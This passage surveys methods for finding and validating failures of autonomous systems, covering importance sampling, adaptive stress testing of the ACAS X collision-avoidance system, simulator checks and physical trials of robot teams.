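Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the risk of failure. It tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a blocked aisle occurs in 1% of missions, but a tester includes it in 500 of 1,000 runs. Each failure in those 500 runs counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 failures. If 100 of them fail, they add 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2% to the estimated risk. Without importance sampling, only about ten of the 1,000 runs would include a blocked aisle.

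Choosing the weights is harder when conditions change throughout a run. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the choice of disturbance depend on the current state of the simulation. On four test systems, their estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary random sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling.

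A QD archive could help estimate the probability of failure by showing where to sample more heavily. This matters most when a system fails in several unrelated ways. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) illustrates this with two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, drawn from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A failure occurs when x₁ is at least 3 and x₀ is either at least 3 or at most −3. Random sampling would find about one failure in every 274,000 draws. An optimiser is likely to find failures on only one side, which would halve the estimated risk. An archive with x₀ as a measure has separate cells for the two sides.

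*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly notes that searches for individual failures usually find only a limited part of the failures that exist.

### Searching for the most probable failure

Adaptive stress testing considers probability during the search itself. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which a program chooses the disturbances, such as wind or another pilot's movements. It receives

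- a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't, so that near misses guide the search
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability along the way.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, suppose a drone crashes either after three moderate gusts, each with probability 0.1, or after a single extreme gust with probability 0.0001. The three gusts together have probability 0.001, so the search ranks that crash higher. A QD search that scores only the damage would rank the two crashes equally.

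The researchers applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. They obeyed instructions after a delay of three or five seconds.

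Of 100 encounters between two aircraft, 18 led to a near collision. When three aircraft converged on one point, 25 out of 100 encounters did. Given the same computing time, random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

The 18% is how often the search succeeded, not the risk of a collision. A separate test ran a later version of ACAS X on almost six million simulated encounters, and about 1.7 in 10,000 led to a near collision.

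The three-aircraft searches found a failure that cannot occur with two aircraft. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, with one told to climb and the other to descend. In rare cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X gave them all the same climb rate. They flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. It is a good example of why testing robot teams only in pairs is insufficient.

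Lee and colleagues also searched for cases that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, TCAS. They found 28 near collisions, from only ten of 2,700 starting positions. A search for cases that TCAS handled worse found 39, from 22 starting positions. Comparing starting positions is fairer than comparing cases, because the search kept up to ten similar runs for each position.

Moss, Lee and colleagues later applied the approach to software that predicts an aircraft's path (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020). The approach found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and those failures were more probable.

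The kind of failure with the most probable single route is not always the most probable kind overall. If one kind has a single route with a probability of one in a million, and another has 1,000 routes, each with a probability of one in 100 million, the second kind is ten times as likely. The estimated probabilities also depend on the model of disturbances. Lee and colleagues say that sudden climbs into another aircraft's path are even rarer than their model predicts, because it omits the early warnings that real pilots get.

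The two approaches could be combined by having a QD search rank all failing scenarios by probability, so that each cell stores its most probable failure instead of its most severe one. A tester would then see which kinds of failure need only slightly unusual conditions.

### Testing whether a failure is real

A failure may exist only because of an error in the simulator. One check is to change details that the simulator approximates, such as friction or the time step. If a jam disappears when the time step is halved, the simulator probably caused it. Repeating the test in a second simulator gives stronger evidence, as in Biagiola and colleagues' comparison of two car simulators. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), results on which two simulators agree should be less flaky. However, both simulators may leave out the same detail. *SensoDat*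 (2024) reports that drones behave differently in reality than in simulated tests, so only a physical trial can settle the question.

Some scenarios could never arise, even though every object in them is in a legal place. In one ACAS X failure, the aircraft started in positions that Lee and colleagues were not sure real aircraft could reach. The same doubt applied to MADRID's football formations. A tester can start the simulation earlier, from an ordinary situation, and search for normal events that lead to the suspicious state. A tester can also collect starting states from long runs. The benchmark in *HolidayFactory 1.0* does not reset the scene between jobs, so each job starts with the scene as the previous jobs left it.

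Other failures can happen, but no controller could prevent them. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop, so it cannot avoid a box that falls 1.5 m ahead of it in a narrow aisle. When testers cannot do such a calculation, they can try other controllers in the same scenario, much as MADRID does with its reference policies. If any of them succeeds, the failure was avoidable, but if they all fail, an untested controller might still succeed. Finding unavoidable failures can still help the site's operator, who could prevent the collision with the box by limiting the robots to 1.7 m/s.

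Finally, a hundred elites may all fail for the same reason. The most direct check is to fix one fault and rerun them all. If 80 now succeed, that fault probably caused those 80 failures, though the fix may also have made the robots more cautious in general. The tester should then run a new search, for the reasons seen in Wei's repaired swarms.

Delta debugging helps to find the cause of a failure by removing parts of the scenario, such as obstacles or robots, for as long as the failure persists. Noise makes this unreliable. If a team fails half the time in a layout, one successful run after an obstacle is removed is little evidence that the obstacle mattered. Five successes in a row would be fairly good evidence, since they would happen only 3% of the time if the obstacle made no difference.

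A failure may have more than one cause. Lee and colleagues sorted their near collisions by hand and found that most had several contributing factors, such as a turn, a change of altitude and a pilot's delayed response.

### Physical teams and official test bodies

None of the QD studies described so far reports reproducing a generated scenario with several physical robots. The recreations of table-top failures used one robot arm and one person, and Swarmbug's six drones flew a course that did not come from a QD search.

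A first physical test can be small if the tester chooses a failure that is frequent in fresh simulations. If the simulated team fails 80% of the time, five physical runs without a failure would be strong evidence that the simulator is wrong, because the chance of such a result would be about one in 3,000 if the simulator were right. Rarer failures need many more runs. The test should also include a similar scenario that the simulated team handles well, because otherwise a physical team that fails everywhere would appear to confirm the prediction.

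The QD studies also don't report that any civil or defence test body has used their scenarios. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* has authors at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, but it uses QD to design controllers rather than test scenarios.

Adaptive stress testing has come closer to official use. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the ACAS X validation team, received the prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration and reported their results to the developers to guide improvements and help assess the risk. In September 2018, RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. However, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability can guarantee how a system will perform, because they don't necessarily cover every scenario.
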